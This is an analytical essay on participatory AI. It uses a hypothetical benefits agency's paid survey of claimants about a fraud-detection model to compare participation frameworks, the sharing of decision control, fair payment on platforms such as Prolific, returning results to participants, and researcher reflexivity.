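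The frameworks disagree much more about other methods. Nesta classes public deliberation as consultation, including a council of 50 people who discussed biometric technology in workshops over six months. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which convened that council, puts deliberation under "involve" and "collaborate". The Alan Turing Institute puts citizens' juries, another form of deliberation, at the top of its scale, under "empower". Birhane and colleagues put focus groups in the same category as surveys, but the Turing booklet places them one degree higher than surveys, under "partner".

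The frameworks consistently rank surveys low. This is evidence for the low ranking, but weaker evidence than the number of frameworks suggests. The Ada Lovelace Institute took its description of consulting, including attitude surveys, from Arnstein, and Delgado and colleagues based their spectrum partly on her ladder. To some extent, the newer frameworks therefore repeat her judgement instead of confirming it. The Nesta levels draw on citizen science and other participatory research, so their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence.

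### The claimants' survey in six frameworks

The table assumes the original version of the survey, in which the agency writes the questions and promises nothing about the outcome.

| Framework | Where the survey belongs | What ranks lower | What could change its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloane and colleagues | Consultation, with some features of work | The authors give no ranking | Using the answers as training data would make it work |
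| Delgado and colleagues | Consult in form; less clear on the other dimensions | Nothing | Claimants could help to set the questions and decide the result |
| Birhane and colleagues | Process improvement | Algorithmic improvement is less reciprocal | A community of claimants could run the project for its own ends |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Consult, if the agency reports back | Inform | Without feedback, it would not meet the promise of this step |
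| Nesta | Consultation | Nothing | Claimants could test or help to build the model |
| Alan Turing Institute | Consult | Inform | Claimants could share in setting the agenda |

The label "minimum level" most clearly fits the framework from Delgado and colleagues, at least for the form of the survey, and the one from Nesta, which Tahaei and colleagues do not cite for the claim. It nearly fits the frameworks from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Both place informing below consulting, but people who are only informed contribute nothing, so consulting is the lowest level at which their views reach the organisation.

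Whether the claim holds in the framework by Sloane and colleagues depends on interpretation. Their distinction between designing for people and designing with them can support it, but they did not state an order for their three categories, and Tahaei and colleagues add one by calling them "levels". If "minimum" means the least reciprocal kind of participation, the claim fails for Birhane and colleagues, because they say the least reciprocal kind is participation to improve algorithms.

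The claim also fails for questionnaires in general. Tahaei and colleagues recommend that researchers create surveys with the communities concerned. Delgado and colleagues give helping to write the research questions and choose the methods as an example of owning the process. A survey that an association of claimants designed and controlled would therefore belong at the top of their scheme, even if each respondent answered only once, for £5.

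None of these placements shows whether the agency changed anything. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects from public documents, records influence on decisions separately from the roles people played and the institution involved. The influence entry for the claimants' survey would have to stay empty until the agency published what it did with their answers.

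## Empowerment and who controls the decision

If the benefits agency published what it did with the 600 claimants' answers, readers could judge how far the survey changed the fraud model. Changing the model is only part of empowerment as Birhane and colleagues define it, which is the degree to which participants shape the participatory relationship and ultimately the project or product. Claimants could affect the model without affecting the relationship. For example, the agency might respond to their answers by raising the score at which the model flags a claim, but still decide on its own what to ask, whom to ask and whether to ask again.

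Birhane and colleagues illustrate empowerment with Masakhane, an online community that works on machine translation for African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves without entry requirements or fixed roles, so the same person could both supply sentences and help build a model. Meeting agendas were public and members voted on them. Members also collected, annotated and analysed the language data, and worked out the research process together as they went. The translation project produced 46 benchmarks (standard tests of how well a system translates) for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

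Respondents to a paid survey have nothing like this influence. But Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may still take most of the gains from a project like Masakhane. Even if the community controls the project, a company with more data and computing power could use the project's datasets and tools in its own products without supporting the community, and could become the recognised authority on African languages.

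### Five parts of a decision

An organisation can share some parts of a decision and keep others. These parts include setting the question, writing the possible answers, deciding whether "do not build it" is one of them, interpreting the replies and making the final decision. In the basic version of the claimants' survey, the agency does all five.

The agency chose the survey's subject, the fraud model. Claimants might have preferred to talk about late payments or how hard it is to reach a caseworker. By the time they could say so, the agency would have designed the survey and spent the money. Claimants would have more say over the subject if the agency met a few of them before drafting anything.

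A survey's answer options can also leave out a policy that respondents would prefer. Suppose the agency asks whether claimants would accept 2, 5 or 10 wrong flags per 100 honest claims. Under all three options, a flag delays payment. A claimant who thinks the agency should keep paying until a caseworker has checked the flag cannot choose that policy, though it might protect honest people better than a lower error rate would.

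Birhane and colleagues list questions for anyone planning a participatory project, including how participants can question the existence of the tool itself, rather than only help to reduce its harms, and whether they can influence decisions from earlier phases. The agency already uses its model, so questioning its existence would mean asking whether to switch it off. That option is easy to add to a questionnaire, but it would be a real option only if the agency were prepared to act on it, which is unlikely if it has just signed a five-year contract for the software.

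How the agency interprets the answers can matter as much as what it asks. If 55% of respondents called the error rate acceptable, the agency could announce that most claimants supported the model, even if most of the respondents whom the model had wrongly flagged called the rate unacceptable. Claimants could check the agency's interpretation if the agency published the anonymised answers or asked some respondents to comment on the draft report.

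There is a reasonable argument for leaving the final decision with the agency. Birhane and colleagues hold that participation is not the best mechanism for decisions that belong to democratic institutions, and that coercive law enforcement needs a stronger form of legitimacy. Fraud checks come close to coercive law enforcement. Taxpayers also have a stake in them, and voters can remove the government responsible. The argument is much weaker for a private company, which voters cannot remove. It also applies only to the final decision, so the agency could let claimants help write the questions and check the interpretation, and still answer to elected politicians for what it did.

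### School places in San Francisco

People can lack control over the options even when their answers strongly affect the outcome. Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this case in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* using the system San Francisco introduced in 2011 to assign children to public schools. Families could rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm satisfied the rankings as efficiently as the number of places allowed. Some children had priority, such as younger siblings of current pupils, and a lottery broke ties.

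These parents affected the outcome far more than survey respondents usually do, because their rankings fed directly into their children's school assignments. Even so, the school board voted in 2018 to redesign the system. Many families were dissatisfied, and schools were still heavily segregated even though the district had wanted diverse classrooms.

Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and analysed the district's policy documents. They argue that such a system rests on three assumptions: that people have fixed preferences among the options, that those preferences capture everything they value and need, and that some combination of the preferences is best for the group. The second assumption fails most clearly. The African American Parent Advisory Council complained that the system pushed children out of their communities in search of a good school. It wanted the district to create strong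 programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods and protect local children's access to them, which parents could not express by ranking the 72 existing schools.

A ranking can also hide the reason for a choice. Some parents had no car, and no school bus ran to the schools they might have wanted. If they ranked a nearby school first, the algorithm would treat this as a preference for that school rather than a sign that they needed a bus. The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many of them still enrolled in under-served schools.

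The argument is strongest against closed questions, since an open question would let parents ask for a better school nearby. Robertson and Salehi also write that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources. They suggest that families could weigh factors such as distance and language programmes, or say which groups of children should have priority, after public discussion of which factors to include. This would give families a say in the rules as well as in their own child's place.

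Families would also need to know what each rule does. In 2014, a doctoral student showed San Francisco officials simulations of a proposal to rank local children above those from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations suggested the change would hinder equal access to education, and the officials rejected it. Robertson and Salehi want families to have tools like this too. The benefits agency could similarly use a survey to show claimants how many honest claims the model would flag at each score before asking them to choose one.

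### How much control AI projects have shared

Delgado and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on practice up to 2023. They analysed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. In 68 of the projects, researchers elicited people's preferences or values, for example through surveys, interviews or role-playing. In 57 of those, they met people only once. One-time contact is therefore common well beyond paid questionnaires.

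| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features, its objective or the threshold for a decision | 8 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The project leaders also chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. The claimants' survey could do better than most of the field in one respect if the agency asked claimants where to set the score for flagging a claim, because nine in ten of the projects did not invite participants' input on such decisions.

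Delgado and colleagues explain the zero in the table by noting that these were AI projects from the start, so nobody could rule out AI. A team that participants had talked out of using AI would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system, so the sample was unlikely to include one. People sometimes reject the result later. One of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed had worked with a nonprofit centre that benefited from the research but chose not to use the algorithm in its daily work. The centre could refuse because it would have run the algorithm itself, an opportunity that survey respondents don't have.

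Research published since then suggests that companies share even less control. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who develop AI and interviewed ten of them. Although 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. None of the interviewees described setting a system's objectives together with its intended users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said the objective came from their own management or a customer's. Eight of the ten saw potential conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what they might learn by involving people.

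These percentages are rough, because Kallina and colleagues recruited volunteers on social media and drew 99 of their 130 respondents from Prolific. Some of the best evidence that companies rarely share control therefore comes from a paid one-time survey. A survey suited this research because the aim was to learn how common certain practices were, and respondents could report that without being given any control.

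*Voices in the Loop* is more encouraging. People helped define the problem in 85 of its 131 projects and took part in governance in 72, and community-led projects were the most common type. However, the collection includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and its author warns against treating the counts as estimates for the whole field. The counts show only that people can have a say early on. Even in this favourable sample, people took part in developing the model in just nine projects.

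The findings of two other reviews fall in between. *The Right to AI* (2025) discusses nine participatory projects and finds that many prioritize sharing knowledge over sharing power. *Scenarios in Computing Research* finds that participants helped create the scenarios in 17 of 59 works, but without authority equal to the researchers'. Control over an imagined future is easier to share than control over a product, because nobody has to build what the participants come up with.

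### Time and money

Many people who run these projects would like to share more control. The researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that targets set by senior managers, short funding periods, and universities' demand for quick publications limited how much they could share. Some limits were legal. For example, children affected by a system could not legally make decisions about it. One interviewee, whose project allocated resources, had participants train models to vote on their behalf because the project could not ask volunteers to vote a hundred times a day.

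Kim and colleagues heard similar accounts. Community organisations need money for their own staff as well as for participants, and there is little funding to maintain a system once a project ends. One researcher regretted leaving out a group of affected people, but including them could have added years to the study.

These costs are real, but people sometimes exaggerate what the alternative would require. An interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean people "literally coming to the office with me and making every decision". The researchers call this a straw man, and the claimants' case supports them. At £20 an hour, the agency could pay 12 claimants to attend six two-hour meetings for £2,880, slightly less than it would pay the 600 respondents. The meetings would cost more overall because the agency would also need a facilitator, a room, travel money and staff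 who had time to listen. But that cost would hardly be prohibitive for a public agency about to automate part of its fraud checks.

### Models that serve too many settings

Developers of general-purpose models have a better excuse than the benefits agency, whose model has one purpose and affects people the agency can list. A foundation model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks, and its developer cannot know everyone it will affect. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that this puts a "participatory ceiling" on communities' influence over such a model.

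Their first reason for the ceiling is that a few well-resourced companies control most foundation models and have little incentive to share that control. These companies answer to shareholders, often bear no legal liability for what others do with their models, and may fear that outside partners will criticise them in public. In one experiment, Anthropic let about 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own, but the company chose which rules to keep and dropped those that divided people.

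The other reason would hold even if a government or a charity built the model. People know most about their own circumstances, but a general model needs rules that apply everywhere. Suresh and colleagues give the example of asking a high-school teacher two questions: whether a chatbot should value being respectful above conveying clear intentions, and what risks an AI tutor would pose in that teacher's own classroom. The teacher can answer both but has special knowledge only about the second.

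Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, found the same problem in a programme that OpenAI launched in 2023. The company gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to participate, and required every experiment to include at least 500 people. Most teams asked a representative sample to submit statements and vote on them, then looked for consensus. Moats and Ganguly argue that the programme assumed participation had to work at scale and concern a single general model. One team, Ubuntu-AI, avoided the ceiling by choosing a smaller model with a specific use. It worked with African artists on an image generator that would train on their work with consent and trace each image to the artists it drew on, so those artists could be credited or paid.

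### Participation closer to a use

Suresh and colleagues propose keeping general models but moving most participation away from them. They distinguish three layers, named after the parts of a floor. The "foundation" is the general model. Above it, the "subfloor" contains the shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care. Bodies like unions, charities or local governments would own this layer. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place, where the people it affects would help decide whether to use it.

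One of the proposal's examples is software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. It may misunderstand some accents and dialects, and a single clinic is unlikely to have enough data to find out. Under the proposal, patient organisations from different communities would pool recordings, name the risks that worried them most, and use the data to improve and test a shared speech model. Patients and staff at each hospital would then discuss whether they wanted the software. They could refuse it, or accept it without repeating all the testing.

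This proposal answers part of the practical objection. It is much clearer whom to involve in medical note-taking than in "AI", people can talk about harms they have experienced, and many hospitals can share the cost of one set of tests. But Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that participation would still take time and energy from people who may already be disadvantaged. Their three examples are also hypothetical, although they discussed each with an expert in the field.

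In journalism, bodies in the subfloor could make the developer of the foundation model change something, because publishers and writers own articles that developers want. Suresh and colleagues suggest that publishers and writers could pool their copyright claims and demand payment or the removal of their work. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, quotes a call to go further and have journalists own and lead the development of language models. In the finance example, by contrast, cardholders would report unfairly declined payments, and working groups would turn the reports into guidance. The firms would apply that guidance to their own products, so they would keep control of the decision.

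Benefit claimants are more like the cardholders than the journalists. Suppose the agency replaced its fraud model with a general model that reads claim forms. Claimants' organisations could agree on tests that any such system must pass, and a survey of 600 people could show them which mistakes worry claimants most. If the agency gave claimants a binding vote on whether to use the system, they could keep it out of their own claims. But they would have little power to change how the model works, because they own nothing its developer needs.

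## Reciprocity and whether payment is a fair return

Unlike benefit claimants, Māori speakers in New Zealand had data that developers wanted. Over ten days in 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of te reo Māori, their language, for a project called Te Hiku NLP. That was enough to build spell-checkers, grammar assistants and speech recognition. Open-data initiatives encourage people to share such collections, so the community had to act to keep this one from companies. It established the Māori Data Sovereignty Protocols to control its data and technology. The speakers argued that if they shared the recordings, companies with no connection to the language would shape its future. They insisted that Māori people build any technology based on the recordings and be its main beneficiaries.

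Birhane and colleagues use the Māori case to explain reciprocity, a two-way relation in which participants receive a "fair or proportionate return" for the value they contribute. They care about net benefit because people who gain from a project may also be among those whom technology harms most. The Māori community's return was control over the recordings, the first claim on any tools, and the right to refuse uses that did not serve it.

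If the return only has to be proportionate to the contribution, paid surveys are easier to defend than the speech case might suggest. A company could reuse 300 hours of annotated speech for years, whereas the 600 claimants in the fraud model example each gave 15 minutes of opinions. Nobody would expect them to own the model in return, and the £5 each received is a good rate, equivalent to £20 an hour.

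The payment looks smaller when compared with the value of the answers. Suppose the survey helped the agency avoid 1,000 wrong flags that would each have cost £100 in staff time. The agency would save £100,000, and the £3,000 it paid in fees would be 3% of that. But 1,000 honest claimants would also get their money without delay, including many who never saw the questionnaire. Claimants as a group can therefore receive a much larger return than the fee, but only if the agency acts on the answers.

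### Recognition or closure

The fee can be read as recognising labour. Sloane and colleagues ask for payment because people's work improves systems that others own. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* extends the idea to all participation, direct or indirect, and suggests that the right compensation depends on how passive the contribution was, its purpose and the expertise it required. It adds that people become mistrustful when they repeatedly give valuable data to others who profit from it. On this reading, £5 acknowledges that a claimant's experience of the benefits system has value, and asking for it for free would be worse.

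The other reading is that the fee is all the participant is owed. Jun, Arian and Reinecke (2018), in *The Potential for Scientific Outreach and Learning in Mechanical Turk Experiments*, observe that researchers on Amazon's marketplace usually consider the transaction complete once a participant finishes the last task. If a claimant later asked what the agency had learned, it could refuse to tell her on the grounds that it had already paid her £5.

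These readings are compatible, because a fee doesn't have to be the whole return. Employees receive wages and may also own shares in the company. The consent form could likewise promise claimants both £5 and a summary of the results. Abolishing the fee would not give them any claim on the results. The objection is to organisers who treat the fee as the end of their obligations.

Payment can also affect whether people feel free to refuse. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) distinguishes undue influence, where researchers offer so much money that people join a study against their interests, from coercion, where someone threatens harm or the loss of a benefit. Five pounds for a harmless questionnaire is unlikely to be undue influence. Coercion is a more realistic worry, because claimants depend on the agency for their income and might fear that it would notice a refusal. The agency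 could reduce this fear by having independent researchers run the survey without telling it who answered.

### What a fair fee leaves open

A fair fee compensates people for their time and prevents the most obvious form of exploitation, which is getting their work for little or nothing. But people can be paid fairly and still not learn what the survey found or what the organisers will do with their answers.

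In *An Investigation into Black and Brown Communities' Engagement with Data & Technology*, Al-Haque, Thompson and colleagues (2025) asked 60 technology users what would make them more comfortable with others using their data. The most common answer, from 51 of them, was transparency about how researchers collected and analysed the data and what resulted. Trust in the organisation came next, with 45. Many were dissatisfied with giving consent once and then hearing nothing, and one wanted to know where to find the results. Even with consent, 31 were uncomfortable with for-profit companies using their data, while 36 were comfortable with or indifferent to its use in research.

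The researchers recruited a small sample through a community organisation and at a local event, so the percentages may not hold more widely. But the results suggest that a company cannot assume people would accept the same terms from it as from a university.

Researchers can settle a fee in advance more easily than they can settle how people's answers will later be used. Prolific's *Participants' personal data* requires researchers to tell people before they start why they are collecting personal data, how they will use it, who will receive it and how long they will keep it. This lets respondents decline to take part, but not negotiate the terms. McKee recommends that consent forms also state the point after which researchers can no longer find and withdraw a particular person's answers.

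Publishing anonymised answers would let claimants check the agency's interpretation, but anyone else could also use the data for any purpose, and the agency could not take it back. The Māori community kept control of its recordings by refusing to release them. As a compromise, the agency could give the survey answers to a claimants' organisation and let it decide on further requests for access.

The recruitment platform holds data too. The University of Washington's *Prolific user agreement*, a notice to its engineers, reports that the university's privacy and procurement offices have "major concerns" about Prolific's terms of service and use of data. The university still lets researchers use Prolific in departments whose chair has approved it.

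### What researchers paid and what they reported

McKee cites an older finding, by Hara and colleagues in 2018, that the median participant on one popular research platform earned only $2 an hour. Time spent looking for studies and reading instructions lowers people's hourly earnings, even when the rate for the study looks acceptable.

Researchers also often failed to report what they had paid. McKee counted papers with human participants at two large AI conferences:

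| Conference | Papers with participants | Reported pay | Reported consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | 304 | 102 (34%) | 133 (44%) |
| AAAI, 2021–2023 | 534 | 104 (19%) | 14 (3%) |

Overall, about a quarter of the papers reported pay. Some of the other studies may have paid well, but readers could not tell. Most of the survey papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed also did not report pay.

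Other fields have disclosed how they pay crowdworkers more often, which shows that AI researchers could have disclosed more. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, found that psychology papers using crowdworkers frequently disclosed payment and ethics review, while papers at leading AI venues did so far less often despite similar guidance. Ramírez et al. (2021), in *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments*, found that at least 70% of the papers they analysed explained how workers were rewarded. Studies of crowdsourcing treat the reward as part of the experiment, which may be why they report it more often.

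Platform rules now provide some of the pay protection that researchers neglected. Prolific raised its hourly minimum, which had been £5 or $6.50 since 2014, to the current £6 or $8. It calculates the rate from the median time participants take, so researchers can't pay less by underestimating a study's length. In the company's example, a researcher offers £2 for a 20-minute study, or £6 an hour, but people typically need 40 minutes, so the rate falls to £3 an hour. The researcher would have to add £2 per person to return to the minimum. Researchers have 22 days to correct an underpaying study, and Prolific suspends the accounts of those who don't comply.

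The rule uses the median completion time, so slower respondents can earn less than the minimum rate. Someone who reads with difficulty may take twice as long as the median for the same money. The claimants' survey has a wide margin, because its £5 payment would fall below £6 an hour only for a claimant who spent more than 50 minutes on it. The rule also leaves out the time people spend looking for studies.

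### One survey in two countries

A single hourly rate can be generous in one country and poor in another. Tahaei and colleagues faced this problem in their pilot, since $10 an hour buys more in Chile than in the United States. McKee recommends that researchers consider basing pay on a living wage, but they would still have to decide whose living wage to use.

Suppose researchers want 100 people in each of two countries to complete a half-hour survey on Prolific, and the living wage is $20 an hour in country A and $6 in country B.

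| Rule | Fee in A | Fee in B | Share of living wage, A and B | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform minimum for everyone | $4 | $4 | 40% and 133% | $800 |
| Local living wage, but at least the platform minimum | $10 | $4 | 100% and 133% | $1,400 |
| A's living wage for everyone | $10 | $10 | 100% and 333% | $2,000 |

The first rule treats everyone alike and underpays everyone in country A. The second makes sense if the fee is meant to replace half an hour's living wage, but it pays people in country B less than half as much as people in country A for an identical answer, which is worth just as much to the researchers. If the fee is meant to recognise a contribution, the third rule is fairer.

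The third rule costs $600 more than the second. With only $1,400 to spend, the researchers would have to survey 70 people in each country instead of 100. Some universities also set a maximum rate, as Prolific notes in its advice on rewards, because they worry that high pay pressures people to take part. That worry hardly applies to a harmless opinion survey. Paying at least a living wage in both countries seems a reasonable minimum, and researchers who then pay different fees should disclose both and explain why.

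Fair pay also benefits researchers. Tahaei and colleagues cite earlier work showing that respondents see low pay as unfair and give worse data in return.

### What the two sides can tell each other

Money is the easiest return to send through a platform. Prolific's *Can researchers offer gift cards or vouchers as payment?* bans vouchers, prizes and physical items, partly because the company cannot check that people receive them. Guidance from the London School of Economics (LSE) notes that non-monetary returns, such as donated equipment, are more common in qualitative fieldwork than in quantitative studies.

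According to Prolific's *How can I contact participants?*, a researcher can send one message to everyone who took part in a study. Messages must relate directly to the study and cannot carry attachments, but a short summary of the survey's findings would seem to qualify. So if the benefits agency didn't tell the 600 claimants what the survey found, it could hardly blame the platform.

Prolific makes a lasting relationship between researchers and respondents harder. Its *Can I ask participants for their personal information/identifiers?* tells researchers not to ask for personal email addresses for sending later updates. This protects respondents' anonymity, but it means researchers must rely on the platform's own channels to reach them if a decision comes two years after the survey.

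Respondents can give limited feedback. After a study on Prolific, they rate how clear the instructions were and how fair the reward felt, and can add comments, according to Prolific's *How to share feedback on a study*. These ratings may help improve the next questionnaire, but respondents give them before there are findings to comment on. To compare experiences with one another, respondents have to go elsewhere, such as online forums or Turkopticon, a website where Mechanical Turk workers rate the people who post tasks.

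Not everyone wants more contact. None of the pilot's respondents wrote to the email address on the consent form. Jun and colleagues made it easier to learn more by showing 45 Mechanical Turk participants an optional button, below their payment code, that led to a page about the research. Eighteen of them (40%) clicked it, and they typically spent 41 seconds on the page, which took about a minute to read.

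The experiment is evidence against the idea that paid respondents care only about the money, although the sample was small and the page explained the background of the research instead of its results. It also suggests that many are content with the fee alone, since the other 27 took it and left.

### Returning the results

Medical research has firmer expectations about telling participants what a study found. *Dissemination of trial results to study participants in Cambodia, Ethiopia and Pakistan* reports that, since 2013, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki has said that participants should have the option to learn the results. Regulations in Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States now include this option. *Designing and Delivering a Dissemination Programme With Co‐Researchers With Intellectual Disabilities* reports that the UK's NHS Health Research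 Authority calls learning the results a right, but that researchers still neglect it.

*Current global practice and implications for future research on disseminating health research*, a review of 96 studies, cites evidence that sharing results improves understanding between researchers and participants. It also finds that researchers get little money or guidance for doing so. Tai, Legoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open science must include effective results dissemination to study participants* that publishing papers and data is not enough. Tahaei and colleagues make a similar point about AI research, where papers are often long, full of jargon and behind a paywall.

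These medical standards don't bind a company that surveys people about chatbots, but such a company has fewer reasons to withhold its results. *The Impact of Research Results Feedback on the Lived Experiences*, a study of older people in South Africa, lists concerns about returning health results, including cost, unnecessary medical procedures and emotional stress. Most of these arise when people learn something about their own bodies, and a claimant who reads that 55% of respondents found the error rate acceptable faces little such risk.

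Sharing results with participants can even replace payment. LabintheWild, a website for online experiments, doesn't pay its volunteers but shows them their own results, such as their thinking style. Jun and colleagues cite research finding that people often take part to learn about themselves or to help science. This works less well for a survey about fraud checks, because a claimant already knows her own opinion. She would more likely want to know what others answered and what the agency did about it.

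### Panels, relationships and their costs

In a panel, researchers question the same people several times, so they can begin each round by telling participants what happened after the last one. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) surveyed workers on three platforms about their experience of such studies. The workers reported about six or seven sessions per study on average, mostly no more than a month apart, and between 95% and 99% said they had completed the study. The true completion rate is probably lower, because people who dropped out and left the platform could not answer. Still, repeated contact through a platform is feasible, and whether it is reciprocal depends on what researchers report back to participants.

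Longer relationships can also give participants knowledge and support. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who run participatory AI projects, most of whom found participants through existing ties with organisations or communities. Some interviewees only gathered information, while others taught participants about machine learning and used what they learned to argue for participants' interests elsewhere. In one project, which collected images of objects, the team explained how AI works so that contributors would understand why it needed pictures taken in different places and lighting, and this also improved the data. The interviewees had an interest in describing their projects favourably, and Cooper and Zafiroglu did not interview the participants.

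Such relationships take up organisers' time and earn them little recognition. Interviewees described data scientists who were frustrated at having less time for technical work, and academic venues that gave little credit for involving people. Participants were also frustrated when discussions of their problems narrowed to the data formats a model required. Sloane and colleagues argue that lasting partnerships need their own budget.

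Participants also have to learn enough to question a system or make decisions about it, which Birhane and colleagues call an epistemic burden. A claimant with small children and an insecure job may reasonably prefer £5 and no further messages. If the agency offered only a year of meetings, it would hear mainly from people with time to spare.

The agency could instead let claimants choose how much contact they want. Sending the results to all 600 would take one message and a few hours of writing. If 60 of them then agreed to two more half-hour rounds at £20 an hour, the agency would pay £1,200 in fees and would have to tell them each time what it had changed.

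## Reflexivity and what researchers find when they examine their own surveys

If the benefits agency tells claimants only what it changed, they don't learn why it asked them about wrong flags, when many of them may have cared more about late payments, or what it hoped to hear. Birhane and colleagues also want organisers to be reflexive, which means critically examining their own aims, assumptions and power. They consider this important for trust between the people involved and for the legitimacy of the results.

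Reflexivity has a long history in qualitative research. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024) describes it as a continuous process in which researchers treat themselves as active participants whose viewpoints influence the work. Pownall and Cordoba, in *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, extend the idea to surveys and experiments. They argue that decisions about whom to sample, which categories to use and which groups to compare are never socially neutral.

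Reflexivity goes beyond good survey technique, which mainly deals with the ways a questionnaire can distort people's answers. Respondents may agree with a statement to be agreeable, pick any adequate answer to finish, or hide an unpopular view. Researchers have standard remedies for some of these problems, such as randomizing the order of the answers. But if every option on the agency's questionnaire makes honest people wait for their money, randomizing the order will not prompt the agency to ask why it offered only those options.

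### Seventeen questions for organisers

Birhane and colleagues wrote 17 questions, in seven groups, to help organisers examine their plans. They offer the questions as a guide, not an exhaustive checklist, and think the exercise matters most when powerful people or institutions call for participation.

| Theme | Number | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and benefits | 2 | Whether the goals support the community's interests, and what participants own and gain |
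| Trust | 3 | How organisers will build trust, understand the history behind distrust and keep the conversation open |
| Power | 3 | How organisers will reduce imbalances with participants and among them, and how participants can question the tool's existence |
| Disagreement and refusal | 2 | How the process allows for disagreement, and whether people could refuse or withdraw without harm |
| Experience | 2 | How participants experience the process, and whether it is more than a collection of individual experiences |
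| Timing and duration | 2 | When participation happens, and whether it happens once or continues |
| Earlier decisions | 3 | Whether participants can affect previous decisions, the choice of data and the plans for evaluation |

The claimants' survey happens once, after the agency has started using the model. It collects only individual experiences because claimants don't hear from one another.

Asking about the history behind distrust is more revealing. Claimants who remember earlier crackdowns may suspect that a questionnaire about fraud is part of an investigation and answer cautiously. If the agency overlooked this, it might mistake a low number of complaints for satisfaction.

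The questions about earlier decisions are the most useful ones to ask before the survey starts. For example, claimants might report that the model often flags people whose working hours change from week to week. The agency can ask in advance whether it could respond by collecting better data on irregular earnings, or by counting wrong flags for these people separately the next time it tests the model. If the contract with the software supplier rules out both, the agency knows before it spends £3,000 on fees that this complaint cannot improve the model.

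### Documenting a dataset in fixed roles

An organiser can reflect carefully and still give participants a narrow task. Birhane and colleagues illustrate this with the Data Card Playbook, a set of activities, templates and instructions for documenting AI datasets. Participants identify who has a stake in a dataset, describe the documentation's readers, and evaluate and refine what they have written. The aim is to make datasets better and more transparent.

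Reflexivity is an indirect benefit of this work. People who have to explain a dataset to outsiders may notice gaps that its makers overlooked, and can give meaningful feedback. But because the purpose is to improve the data, participants have predefined roles and clear tasks, with little or no room to negotiate what the AI system is for. Birhane and colleagues point out that better documentation does not prevent harmful uses. A computer vision system used to target refugees harms them however well it performs.

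If the agency ran a similar exercise, claimants checking the documentation of its fraud data might notice that the data includes missed appointments but not the reasons for them, such as a hospital stay. That correction would be valuable, and the agency would probably not have found it alone. But the claimants would still have had no opportunity to discuss whether missed appointments should count as a sign of fraud.

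### What one team found in its own pilot

Tahaei and colleagues examined their own choices in the six-country pilot and published what they found. They had followed much of the standard advice, including expert review and small trials, but still found problems that these steps had missed.

One problem was that the main questions asked how AI could benefit people or put them at risk. In asking this, the team had adopted a consequentialist view, in which only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. The researchers noted that they could have asked "What rules should a beneficial AI technology follow?", which fits duty-based theories, or how people would describe a generous AI, which fits character-based theories. Someone who thinks a computer should never decide a benefit claim, however well it does so, has no obvious place to say that in a list of benefits and risks.

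The meanings of "risk" and "benefit" also depend on local values and beliefs. Before choosing the final six countries, the team learned that in Japan the word "story" could suggest either factual events or rumours, so a translator would have had to choose between them. The survey was only in English, which the researchers call "exclusionary by design", although some people replied in other languages.

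Practical constraints also affected the study. One team member had money for it, but their institution did not allow the use of Prolific, so another member paid. Prolific's recruitment filter offered only two genders. Everyone in the final sample was familiar with the term "artificial intelligence", and 22% had some technical background. The researchers suspected that people with strong opinions about AI or more experience of it were more likely to take part, though they cited evidence that professional survey-takers on Mechanical Turk choose tasks mainly for the money.

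They also questioned how they had interpreted the answers. They concluded that relying on a US government framework for the question about trustworthy AI had introduced an American bias and might have pushed other cultural views aside. They found few alternatives because most frameworks come from Western countries.

The team considered using AI to translate the questions and answers and to analyse the results, but decided that doing so without telling participants would be wrong. One worry was that a company's language model might absorb the answers. The researchers ask whether participants should in future be able to refuse analysis by AI, or to check an AI-written summary before anyone publishes it.

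Several of these problems would have gone unnoticed however many times the team tested the questions for clarity. The questions about benefits and risks are easy to understand, and respondents answered them at length. The team noticed what was wrong with them only by asking why it had chosen that wording, which is good evidence that reflexivity can reveal problems that survey technique misses.

### The pilot on ten axes

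In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) proposed ten axes for evaluating participation by people without technical expertise. They were examining the move from collecting preferences to participatory design, so their axes suit a survey whose organisers claim to have done more than collect preferences. Tahaei and colleagues used the axes to assess surveys in general and their own pilot. They gave no scores, but their comments amount to the following.

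| Axis | What it covers | How the pilot did |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Who takes part and whom they represent | 282 people, with no attempt to cover the different groups within each country |
| Stage | When people take part | Early, to record attitudes that could inform products or policies |
| Setting | Where people take part and on what terms | Online, for a fee worth more in some countries than in others |
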